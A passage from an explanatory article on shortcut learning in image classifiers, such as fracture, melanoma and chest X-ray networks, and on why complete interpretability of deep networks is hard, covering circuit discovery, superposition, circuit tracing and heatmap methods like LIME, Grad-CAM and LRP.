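After the fullest matching, the network did no better than chance. Hospital details alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, probably because staff send patients with different symptoms to different departments and scanners. A network could also identify the scanner model from an X-ray perfectly and predict, less accurately, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

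This demonstrates a shortcut, but the network had little chance of finding fractures directly. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 pixels across, which may blur a thin fracture, and then reduced it to ten numbers that kept as much of the variation between images as possible. The scanner was the largest source of that variation, so this step tended to keep information about the scanner rather than the bone.

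A hip-fracture network by Gale and colleagues did much better, with an AUC of 0.99 before and after matching, although Badgeley and colleagues could match its patients on fewer details. Gale's team had cropped the pictures around the hip joint, kept them at a higher resolution, checked labels partly by hand and trained on more fractures. Any of these could explain the difference, but the result shows that a network can detect fractures without depending on hospital routine.

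Even an accurate shortcut can mislead a doctor who doesn't know about it. If the network's score already reflects a recent fall, a doctor who adds the fall from the patient's notes counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treated the score and the patient's details as independent evidence. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The difference was small, though a real doctor may combine evidence less consistently than a formula.

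### Ink on the skin

Surgical ink is easy to see, but dermatologists know to ignore it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested its effect on a melanoma network approved as a medical device in Europe. The study used three sets of images of 130 skin lesions, of which 107 were harmless moles and 23 were melanomas. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly increased its false alarms. Heatmaps also linked the blue markings to the false alarms.

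So the ink affected the output, but the reason is less clear. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a theoretical risk that doctors mark the more suspicious-looking lesions, which would make ink more common on melanomas in the training pictures. The network might instead have responded to the ink as it would to the blue-grey colouring of some melanomas, which would cause the same false alarms even if ink and melanoma were unrelated in the training pictures. Counting marked and unmarked lesions in the training data would help show which explanation is right.

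In *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) assessed such a network in Australian primary care clinics. Accuracy in a clinic matters more to patients than accuracy on a curated test set, but it doesn't by itself show which cues a network uses.

### Averages that hide a subgroup

A shortcut can seriously harm some patients while barely affecting average accuracy. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect a chest drain instead of the collapsed lung it treats, because the drain is more obvious.

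Suppose 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung and 800 of them already have a drain. If the network detects 95% of the treated cases and 50% of the untreated ones, it finds 860 of the 1,000. It misses half of the patients who still need treatment, even though its overall detection rate of 86% may look acceptable.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) calls this kind of problem "hidden stratification": one label covers several medically distinct groups, and the average hides poor performance on some of them. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. The paper found differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. It describes three ways to look for such differences: labelling the subgroups in the test set, searching the network's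 errors for patterns, and using an algorithm to group similar pictures. Some gaps arise without a shortcut, because some tumours are harder to see.

Worst-group accuracy, the measure used for Waterbirds, would expose the failure on untreated patients, but only if someone had recorded which patients had drains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the important subgroups often don't match the information that developers have. Group DRO and last-layer retraining, which worked well on Waterbirds, usually need a record of the subgroups too.

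Algorithms that search for subgroups without labels can also miss them. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), methods that flag unusual pictures can miss subtle differences in how a scanner produced them. Methods that group pictures by a network's internal numbers can miss such differences too, because training encourages networks to discard properties that don't matter for the label. Pictures from two scanners could then have similar internal numbers even if the network makes more errors on those from one scanner.

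### Patient attributes that experts cannot see

Networks can also detect things about a patient that experts can't see in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, though experts could not perceive it. Networks can also predict sex and race from brain scans, which clinicians generally can't do reliably.

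If a disease label is more common in one group of patients in the training data, perhaps because doctors diagnosed that group more often, a network could use the group as a cue for the disease. A network that can predict race or sex could take this shortcut, but its ability to predict them doesn't show that it does. Achara and colleagues cite tests on clinical tasks in which models often carried information about age or sex, but this didn't always lead to unfair predictions. Their own method automatically compares heatmaps, which gives only correlational evidence of which cues a model uses.

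Looking at the pictures does little to reveal such a shortcut. A radiologist who saw a highlighted patch of lung could not tell whether the network was responding to disease there or to a sign of the patient's race.

### Traces of the camera

Ordinary photographs also contain invisible cues. A camera's lens and sensor affect the fine detail of a picture, and so does file compression. Ramos and colleagues found in 2025 that vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use, carry information about the camera and the compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues tried to explain why.

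Researchers suspected that camera settings vary with what people photograph. In about 40 million captioned web pictures with recorded settings, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and kitchens. A photographer may likewise use a longer lens for sheep on a distant hillside than for a cat in a kitchen.

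The researchers measured what a network retains by freezing it and training a simple classifier to predict a property of the camera or file from the network's internal numbers. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, before and after two remedies.

| Property | Number of options | Ordinary training (%) | With both remedies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of compression | 6 | 37.3 | 24.7 |
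| Amount of resizing | 3 | 63.4 | 46.9 |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 23.8 | 18.9 |
| Aperture (size of the lens opening) | 17 | 11.9 | 10.5 |

Guessing would give about 17% for compression and 33% for resizing, so the network retained a fair amount of information about both.

A second test checked whether these traces affect the predicted label. The researchers labelled each picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled set. In one version, only pictures with the correct label shared the test picture's compression. In the other, only pictures with wrong labels shared it. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two versions. The same test with resizing gave a difference of 4.2 points, and a similar test with pairs of photographs from smartphones and digital cameras gave 3.5. These effects are small compared with those of a changed background.

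Stojnić and colleagues then linked compression to labels themselves. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet label and varied how many of the label's pictures had that setting. As the link grew stronger, networks carried more information about compression and relied on it more. They became less accurate on the original test pictures but more accurate on test pictures with the same artificial link, so an ordinary test set would have made the shortcut look like an improvement. Networks also became better at detecting resizing and the camera's manufacturer, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

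This demonstrates that a link between compression and labels can create a shortcut. The links that occur naturally in image collections are much weaker, so it is less certain how far they do the same. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), compression and label scored 0.047 in the standard ImageNet collection. When the researchers broke that link by assigning compression at random, the network's ability to detect compression fell almost to chance. But training on randomly compressed pictures may also teach a network to ignore compression, which could explain part of the fall.

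For camera settings, the researchers trained CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million web pictures, with associations of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 between settings and topics. Models trained on the set with the strongest association were consistently the most affected by the camera and the least accurate. Because they made these sets by selecting real photographs, the results are better evidence about ordinary training than the results from artificial compression.

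After ordinary training, information about compression was strongest in the network's middle layers and then declined. With a strong artificial link, it kept increasing through the later layers. Networks therefore seem to discard such traces only when they don't help to predict the label, so grouping pictures by a network's internal numbers is more promising for finding shortcuts than for finding differences the network has learned to ignore.

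The first remedy was to blur pictures, change their colours or turn them grey at random during training. The second was to add a layer to the finished network and train that layer to make compression harder to detect. Together they cut the effect of compression on labels from 2.7 points to 0.3 and the effect of the camera from 3.5 to 1.6, but ordinary accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.5%. The second remedy also reduced sensitivity to properties it had not targeted, so a developer may not need to identify every trace in advance.

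The first remedy also raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues see this as a benefit of relying less on camera traces. But blurring and recolouring also make texture and colour less useful, which would help with sketches even if the photographs contained no camera traces.

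## Why a complete causal explanation of a deep network is impractical

Researchers found most of these shortcuts by suspecting a cue and then testing for it. That approach misses any cue nobody thinks of, whereas a full account of how a network works would include every cue it uses.

In one sense, a developer can already give a complete causal explanation of why ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "sheep", by printing out the network's 25.6 million or so parameters and the roughly four billion multiplications it performed on the photograph. But the printout would explain nothing to a person. Reading the parameters alone, at one a second for eight hours a day, would take nearly two and a half years, and the reader still wouldn't know whether the network relies on grass.

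A complete causal explanation has to describe how every part of a network contributes to its output on every input, in terms a person can follow. Nobody has produced one for a network of this size. The printout includes every part, but in a form nobody can follow. Shane's guess about grass is easy to follow but covers only a few outputs.

### How it computes and how it was trained

Explaining a network can mean showing how it computes "sheep" or why training gave it the parameters it has. Both are possible for the two-parameter sheep model, because its output depends on just two weights, and each weight reflects how well its cue predicts the label.

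The general explanation of how a deep network learns is short. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. We can also explain why training makes it rely on grass without mentioning any particular parameter. Grass predicts the label, so using it lowers the loss.

Explaining the value of one parameter is much harder. Training starts from random numbers and shows the network small batches of pictures in a random order. This randomness doesn't matter in the two-parameter model, because training finds the one best pair of weights regardless. A deep network has many good solutions, and the randomness affects which one it reaches. Fully explaining a single parameter would therefore require a record of the whole training run. A researcher with that record would still have to work out what the parameter does when the network processes a photograph, and the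 obstacles below all concern that question.

### Which properties make a network hard to follow

People have blamed the opacity of deep networks on their size, their continuous numbers, their nonlinear steps and their internal units having no assigned meaning. A simple way to test each explanation is to add that property to a model people can already follow and check whether they can still follow it.

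A model can use continuous numbers and still be understandable. The sheep table used likelihood ratios and probabilities, and a reader can check every row. A nonlinear rule can also be clear, such as "if it is red, say yes to cylinders, otherwise say yes to boxes". Units without an assigned meaning are often combinations of other quantities, as mass is the product of volume and density, and a small model with a few such units is still readable.

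Size alone can make a model opaque. Suppose the sheep calculation used a million cues instead of two, each with its own likelihood ratio. Every ratio would make sense separately, but nobody could say why a photograph got a probability of 0.68, except that hundreds of thousands of cues outweighed the rest. Deleting unimportant parameters doesn't shrink a network enough to fix this. Researchers can often remove 95% of them with little loss of accuracy, but in ResNet-50 that would leave 1.28 million.

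A deep network is harder to follow than the million-cue model, even at the same size. In the million-cue model, each cue's ratio stays the same whatever the other cues do, so a patient researcher could study the ratios one at a time. In a deep network, the effect of one unit depends on the others, and the number of combinations of units grows much faster than the number of units.

### Counting the combinations

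ResNet-50's last set of internal measurements has 2,048 channels, which are units that the network applies at every position in the picture. To learn what happens when any two channels are switched off together, a researcher would have to test 2,048 × 2,047 ÷ 2 = 2,096,128 pairs. Testing each pair on 50,000 photographs, the size of ImageNet's standard test collection, would take about 105 billion runs of the network.

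That is a lot of computing, but it is possible. One machine processing an assumed 5,000 photographs a second would need about eight months, and a large laboratory could divide the work among many machines. In this layer the researcher could even skip testing pairs, because each label's score is a weighted sum of the channels. Removing two channels therefore changes a score by the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. This shortcut doesn't work for earlier layers, because nonlinear steps come after them.

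Larger combinations soon become impossible to test. A layer with 2,048 channels has about 1.4 billion groups of three, and testing them all would take the same machine about 450 years. The total number of groups of all sizes is 2<sup>2,048</sup>, which has 617 digits. Researchers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and they could miss an interaction that nobody suspected. Even the complete results for pairs would fill a table of two million rows, which researchers would still have to explain.

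### Units that respond to several things

Many units don't detect just one recognisable thing, which makes all this harder. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the units of language models are typically polysemantic, meaning that each performs several seemingly unrelated functions. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so has to spread each concept over several of them.

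Two units are enough to show how this can work. Suppose a network has to record grass, wool and fences, and represents each as a pair of numbers:

- grass = (1, 0)
- wool = (−0.5, 0.87)
- fence = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two units' values by that concept's numbers and adds the results. If the picture contains only grass, the check gives 1 for grass and −0.5 for each of the others. A nonlinear step then sets negative results to zero, leaving only grass. With grass and wool together, the units hold (0.5, 0.87), and the checks give 0.5 for grass, 0.5 for wool and −1 for fence. The network still detects the right concepts despite having fewer units than concepts, though the signals are weaker. With all three together, the values cancel to zero and the network detects nothing. The arrangement works well only if most concepts are absent from most pictures.

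Neither unit in this example means "grass". The first changes with all three concepts, so switching it off would remove the evidence of grass but also distort the evidence of wool and fences. A researcher who tested one unit at a time would get a confusing result, even though the computation is simple. This is one reason Fel and colleagues, in their Waterbirds experiments, penalised reliance on a direction across many internal numbers rather than on a single unit. But researchers have to find such directions first, and nobody has a list of all the concepts a large network represents.

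### The search for small circuits

Perhaps most of the network is irrelevant to any one behaviour. Researchers call a part of a network that carries out some behaviour a "circuit", and a small circuit would be much easier to explain than the whole network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find such a circuit in multi-layer perceptrons, a basic kind of network that also forms part of many larger designs.

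In one of their problems, the task is to find a circuit *C* that gives the same output as a given network *M* when it runs alone on a given input *x*, so that *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*). The circuit can have at most *u* units. Without the limit, the problem would be trivial, because the whole network qualifies.

With the limit, the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it, but unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no method can solve the problem for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂<sup>p</sup>-complete, which most researchers believe is harder still. Checking a proposed circuit then means showing that it never differs from the network. A complete explanation needs a circuit that matches on every input, since one that reproduces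 "sheep" for a photograph of a field may not match the network on a photograph of a kitchen.

Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the problem stays hard even when the network is shallow. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of units, or one as close to the smallest in proportion as the researcher likes.

Some more modest questions can be answered efficiently. One is which units respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another, such as pictures with and without grass. Another is which circuit reproduces the output for one input and contains at least one unit whose removal would change that output. To find such a circuit, a researcher can switch units off one after another. If the output is different once every unit is off, it must change at some step, and the units still on just before the first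 change form the circuit. Many of them may contribute nothing. According to Adolfi and colleagues, an existing automated method that removes components one at a time probably finds circuits of this kind, which would explain why its results are sometimes useful but often neither minimal nor accurate on new inputs.

These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every network, but they don't rule out one that works for networks trained on photographs. Researchers can translate the one-input circuit problem into another NP-complete problem, finding values that satisfy a long logical formula, and existing programs often handle practical cases of that problem well. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the experimental evidence so far points the other way. In practice, their proofs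 mean that a researcher who finds a small circuit usually can't be sure it is the smallest, or that it works beyond the inputs tested.

### Several explanations for one network

Even if a researcher found a small circuit that worked perfectly, it might be one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

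Researchers first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the unit's behaviour. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total across all the circuits.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. XOR can be computed in more than one way. We can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or we can check for "A but not B" and "B but not A" separately and accept either. The researchers tested two algorithms by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms predicted the output correctly every time, and there were 159 ways in total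 to match them to the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks. This leaves some hope for image networks, which learn hundreds of labels. However, the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the small final layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that one behaviour in a language model can also yield several distinct circuit descriptions, depending on how researchers carry out the analysis.

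Some of this ambiguity comes from the tests, not the network. All 85 circuits are parts of one network whose computation is fully known. Each works in isolation, but that doesn't show which matters most when the whole network runs. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for every internal state and justify anything it leaves out. But the stricter the test, the closer the explanation comes to the full printout. They also point out that choosing between explanations may be unnecessary if all of them predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. If two accounts of a sheep network both predict that the score will fall sharply when gravel replaces the grass, a developer who only wants to know whether the network relies on grass can use either. The choice matters if the developer plans to edit the circuit, because the two accounts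 may identify different units.

### Tasks without a short description

Even a perfect method can't produce a short explanation if none exists. A network trained on ImageNet has to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, whatever the angle or light. The knowledge this requires may not fit in a short description. The training code is short because it doesn't contain this knowledge, which the network learns from the photographs.

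A BagNet has a simple structure, in which the scores of separate patches are averaged, but a complete explanation of it may not be short. The explanation would have to include which patches count towards "sheep", and a list of every pattern of wool, hoof, grass and fence that does so might be almost as long as the network.

The argument is a conjecture. Nobody has proved that recognising objects has no short description, and people have often found simple laws behind complicated observations, but decades of failed attempts to write by hand rules for recognising everyday objects give the conjecture some support. The argument also applies only to complete explanations. A statement such as "the score falls by 0.75 when gravel replaces the grass" can be short and true even if the network has no short full description.

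### Curves in an image network

The best-known attempt to fully explain part of an image network concerns InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014. In 2021 Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI described ten of its channels in detail. Each channel responds to curves facing a particular way. By reading the parameters, they found that earlier units that detect lines and short arcs raise a curve channel's value when the line or arc fits its curve and lower it when it conflicts. They then used the same principle to set the parameters of a group of curve detectors by hand, and these behaved much like the trained ones.

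Building a working copy is a strong test of an explanation, because one that missed something important would probably produce a poor copy. But the ten curve detectors make up only about 2% of the 480 channels in their layer, and the explanation doesn't cover how the network gets from curves to labels. Later work has traced circuits from recognisable concepts to labels and used them to expose spurious cues, but it too covers only selected behaviours.

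### Proofs about very small models

Since then, much of the most detailed work has used transformers, the design behind language models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closest to covering every input. They trained 151 models to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Each model had one layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

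The model gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, then copies the number with the most weight. The researchers used this explanation to prove that the model has at least a certain accuracy, without trying every input. The better an explanation accounts for the model, the shorter such a proof can be while still giving a useful guarantee.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
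|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Use the model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2 |

The shortest proof in the table needs a tiny fraction of the computing but guarantees only 70% accuracy for models that are almost always right. The guarantee is weak because the explanation leaves out small irregularities. These mostly cancel in practice, but the researchers had no explanation of why, so the proof had to assume they combined in the worst possible way. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing for the same reason.

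The problem would probably be much worse in a deep network. If each of 50 layers could at worst double an error, the proof would have to allow for an error about a quadrillion times its original size, even if the real error never grew. A proof that an image network is accurate would also need an exact definition of the right answer, and there is no exact definition of "a photograph of a sheep" as there is of "the largest of four numbers".

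### Tracing one answer at a time

Anthropic's researchers studied much larger models but tried to explain only one response at a time, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They train a second set of units, called features, to reproduce what certain layers of the original model compute, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any moment. This tends to separate concepts that superposition had mixed together. They then substitute the features for those layers to build a replacement model, and use an attribution graph to show which features influenced which others in producing a particular output.

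In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is much better evidence than the graph, which describes the replacement model and may show a route that the original doesn't use.

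The method leaves a great deal out. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement matched the original's next word or word fragment on only half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the remaining errors with terms they cannot interpret. They also take as given which earlier words the model draws information from, so the graph shows what information moved but not why. A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but the result may still have tens of thousands of connections.

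Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Networks designed to be easier to explain

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished model. After each training step, they set all but the largest parameters to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections and it was harder for a concept to be spread over many units.

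They tested the models on 20 simple Python programming tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model accurate. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies this information to the end of the text.

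The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. One circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is a demanding test of an explanation, and few accounts of image networks have passed such a test so far.

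The explanation of the quotation-mark circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. The other two circuits the researchers examined were more entangled. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method cannot fully explain the most capable models, or produce equally capable ones that people can understand. They raise the possibility that such models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

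### How many parameters have an explanation

A circuit covers only one task, so it doesn't explain what its parameters do in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single parameters across all the text a model normally processes. They set a parameter to zero, recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short descriptions of what those places had in common. In an image network, such a description might be "this parameter matters when the picture contains grass".

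The test for each description restored the parameter only in the places the description picked out. A description passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the parameter only in the other places recovered at most 25%. A description that applied to more than half of the text failed automatically, because otherwise "this parameter always matters" would pass.

The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero parameters with a successful description. In the strictest test, the description had to work reliably across ten further samples of text. Gao and colleagues trained the first model. A "dense" model has no enforced zeros.

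| Model | Text used to write the description (%) | New text (%) | Strictest test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

For the dense models, most descriptions that looked good at first failed the strictest test. Anyone who checks an explanation only against the examples it was based on can expect similar failures. The sparse models did much better, especially for the parameters with the largest effects, about a quarter of which passed. A parameter that is exactly zero contributes nothing and needs no explanation, so the unexplained share of a sparse model is smaller than it appears in the table.

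Even the 15% overstates how much is understood, because the descriptions cover when a parameter matters but not what it does in those cases. The sample also came from only one type of layer. However, a parameter without a short description may belong to a group that has one, which the method would miss. ResNet-50 is dense, like the models that scored 1.5% and 0.4%, but the figure for an image network may differ.

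### Explaining at a chosen level

It may be unreasonable to expect an explanation of every part of a deep network. A litre of air contains more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, but engineers can predict its behaviour from temperature and pressure. Biologists can explain the heart as a pump without tracking every protein. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology because training, like evolution, is a simple process that produces intricate mechanisms. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations make the same comparison in an overview on Neuronpedia, a website about the inner workings of AI models.

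The comparison shows that a system too large for people to follow part by part can still have a short, useful explanation if it is regular enough. For example, if the million cues all had similar likelihood ratios, "most of them were present" would explain the result quite well. Researchers can also record every number inside a network, change any of them and repeat the experiment exactly, which no one can do with a brain. Whether users need an explanation before they trust a model is a separate question, since people accept the judgement of doctors whose brains nobody can explain in full.

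An explanation at a chosen level is still partial, and its value depends on what it leaves out. Engineers can ignore individual molecules because physics explains why their differences average out. Nobody has a comparable theory for trained networks, and the compact proofs lost most of their strength where they needed one. Summarising a COVID-19 detector as "the network detects signs of disease in the lungs", for example, would leave out the left-right markers that DeGrave and colleagues found could change the output.

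## Heatmaps: how they are made and what they show

A heatmap explains one output of one model by scoring how much each part of a picture contributed to a label. Software usually displays the scores as brighter or darker areas over the picture. LIME, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation are common ways to calculate the scores. They work differently, so the same bright patch can mean different things depending on the method.

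### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only a model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which is also known for a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow.

The program divides a picture into patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple model that predicts the network's output from the list of visible patches:

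*g*(*z*) = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>d</sub>z<sub>d</sub>*,

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 if it is grey. The weights are the ones that minimise

Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², with *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²).

Here *f*(*z*) is the network's output for a copy, *D* is the copy's distance from the original picture, and *σ* controls how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. To keep the explanation readable, the program gives only a limited number of patches a nonzero weight, and the heatmap shows these weights.

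Suppose a photograph has four patches, showing a sheep, grass, sky and a fence, and each grey patch in a copy halves that copy's weight. The table gives invented "sheep" outputs for two networks. The sky and fence don't affect either network's output, so the 16 possible copies fall into four cases.

| Visible patches | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep and grass | 0.95 | 0.95 |
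| Sheep without grass | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Grass without sheep | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the first network, grass adds 0.60 to the output when the sheep is visible and 0.75 when it isn't. Copies with the sheep visible count twice as much, so the weight on grass is (2 × 0.60 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 0.65. The same calculation gives the sheep a weight of 0.20 and the sky and fence zero. The heatmap would show a bright field and a much dimmer sheep, which is a fair description of this network.

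The second network needs only one of the two cues, grass or sheep. LIME gives each a weight of 0.31, although greying out the grass alone lowers the output by just 0.03. LIME's simple model gives each cue a separate weight, so it can't represent the fact that either one is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a network may be too nonlinear for any faithful explanation of this form, and suggest reporting how well the simple model fits. Reporting the fit would help here, because the simple model predicts 0.42 for a picture with neither cue, while the network's output is 0.05.

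The result also depends on what replaces a hidden patch. According to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), the program can use grey or the patch's own average colour. A patch of grass filled with its average colour is still green, so a network that responds to green might hardly react. Grey removes the green but produces a picture unlike any training photograph. Neither replacement tests how the network would respond to the same sheep on gravel.

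### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name that makes heatmaps from a network's internal numbers. Near the end of a convolutional network, each channel produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers showing how strongly the channel responds at each position. In ResNet-50, each map has 7 × 7 cells for a picture 224 pixels wide.

The method first calculates gradients, which measure how fast the score for "sheep" would change if a number in a feature map rose slightly. It averages them over each map to get one weight per channel:

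*α<sub>k</sub>* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i,j*</sub> ∂*y*/∂*A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>*,

where *y* is the score, *A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>* is the value of channel *k* in cell (*i*, *j*), and *N* is the number of cells. The brightness of each cell is then

*H<sub>ij</sub>* = max(0, Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *α<sub>k</sub>A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>*).

Suppose a grass channel has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5 in one cell over the field, while a fence channel has a value of 2 and a weight of −0.3. The cell's brightness is 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. If the total were negative, the cell would be blank, so the map leaves out evidence against the label. The map is also coarse because each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

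A heatmap cell over the sheep can be bright because of evidence from elsewhere in the picture. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested whether a network's internal numbers at one part of an object describe only that part. Using DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, they found that numbers from a bird's wing predicted the features of its head almost as well as numbers from the head did. Certain heads and wings go together, which could explain some of this, so they also tested a version that hid the rest of the bird before the network processed the picture. In that version, numbers from one part predicted the features of another much less accurately.

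They targeted a family of models that select object parts from deep layers, not Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM also uses deep layers, and Wang and Lu's experiments showed that a cue's influence spread to other positions as it passed through a network. So even when a heatmap highlights the sheep, some of the evidence could have come from the field.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score for a label and works backwards, dividing it among the units in each layer until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule is

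*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*z<sub>ij</sub>* ÷ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *z<sub>ij</sub>*) *R<sub>j</sub>*,

where *R<sub>j</sub>* is the relevance of unit *j*, and *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the contribution of an earlier unit *i* to it, calculated as the value of unit *i* times the weight between them. If a grass unit contributes 4 to a "sheep" score of 6 and a wool unit contributes 2, they get relevances of 4 and 2. The grass unit then divides its 4 among the units that activated it. Each step preserves the total, so the pixel scores add up to the original score.

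Rules for assigning relevance differ in how they treat negative contributions. If one unit contributes 4 and another −3, the score is 1, and the basic rule assigns them relevances of 4 and −3. A common variant counts only positive contributions and assigns 1 and 0. Both pairs of relevances add up to the score, but the two rules produce different heatmaps for the same network.

Dividing up a score also doesn't show which part decided the label, a problem that also affected the heatmap count of CLIP's background-driven errors.

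### The photographer's tag

The best-known success of heatmaps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper compares a neural network with an older type of program, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier collects statistics about small local patterns in several areas of a picture and combines them in a linear formula. The two programs did about equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

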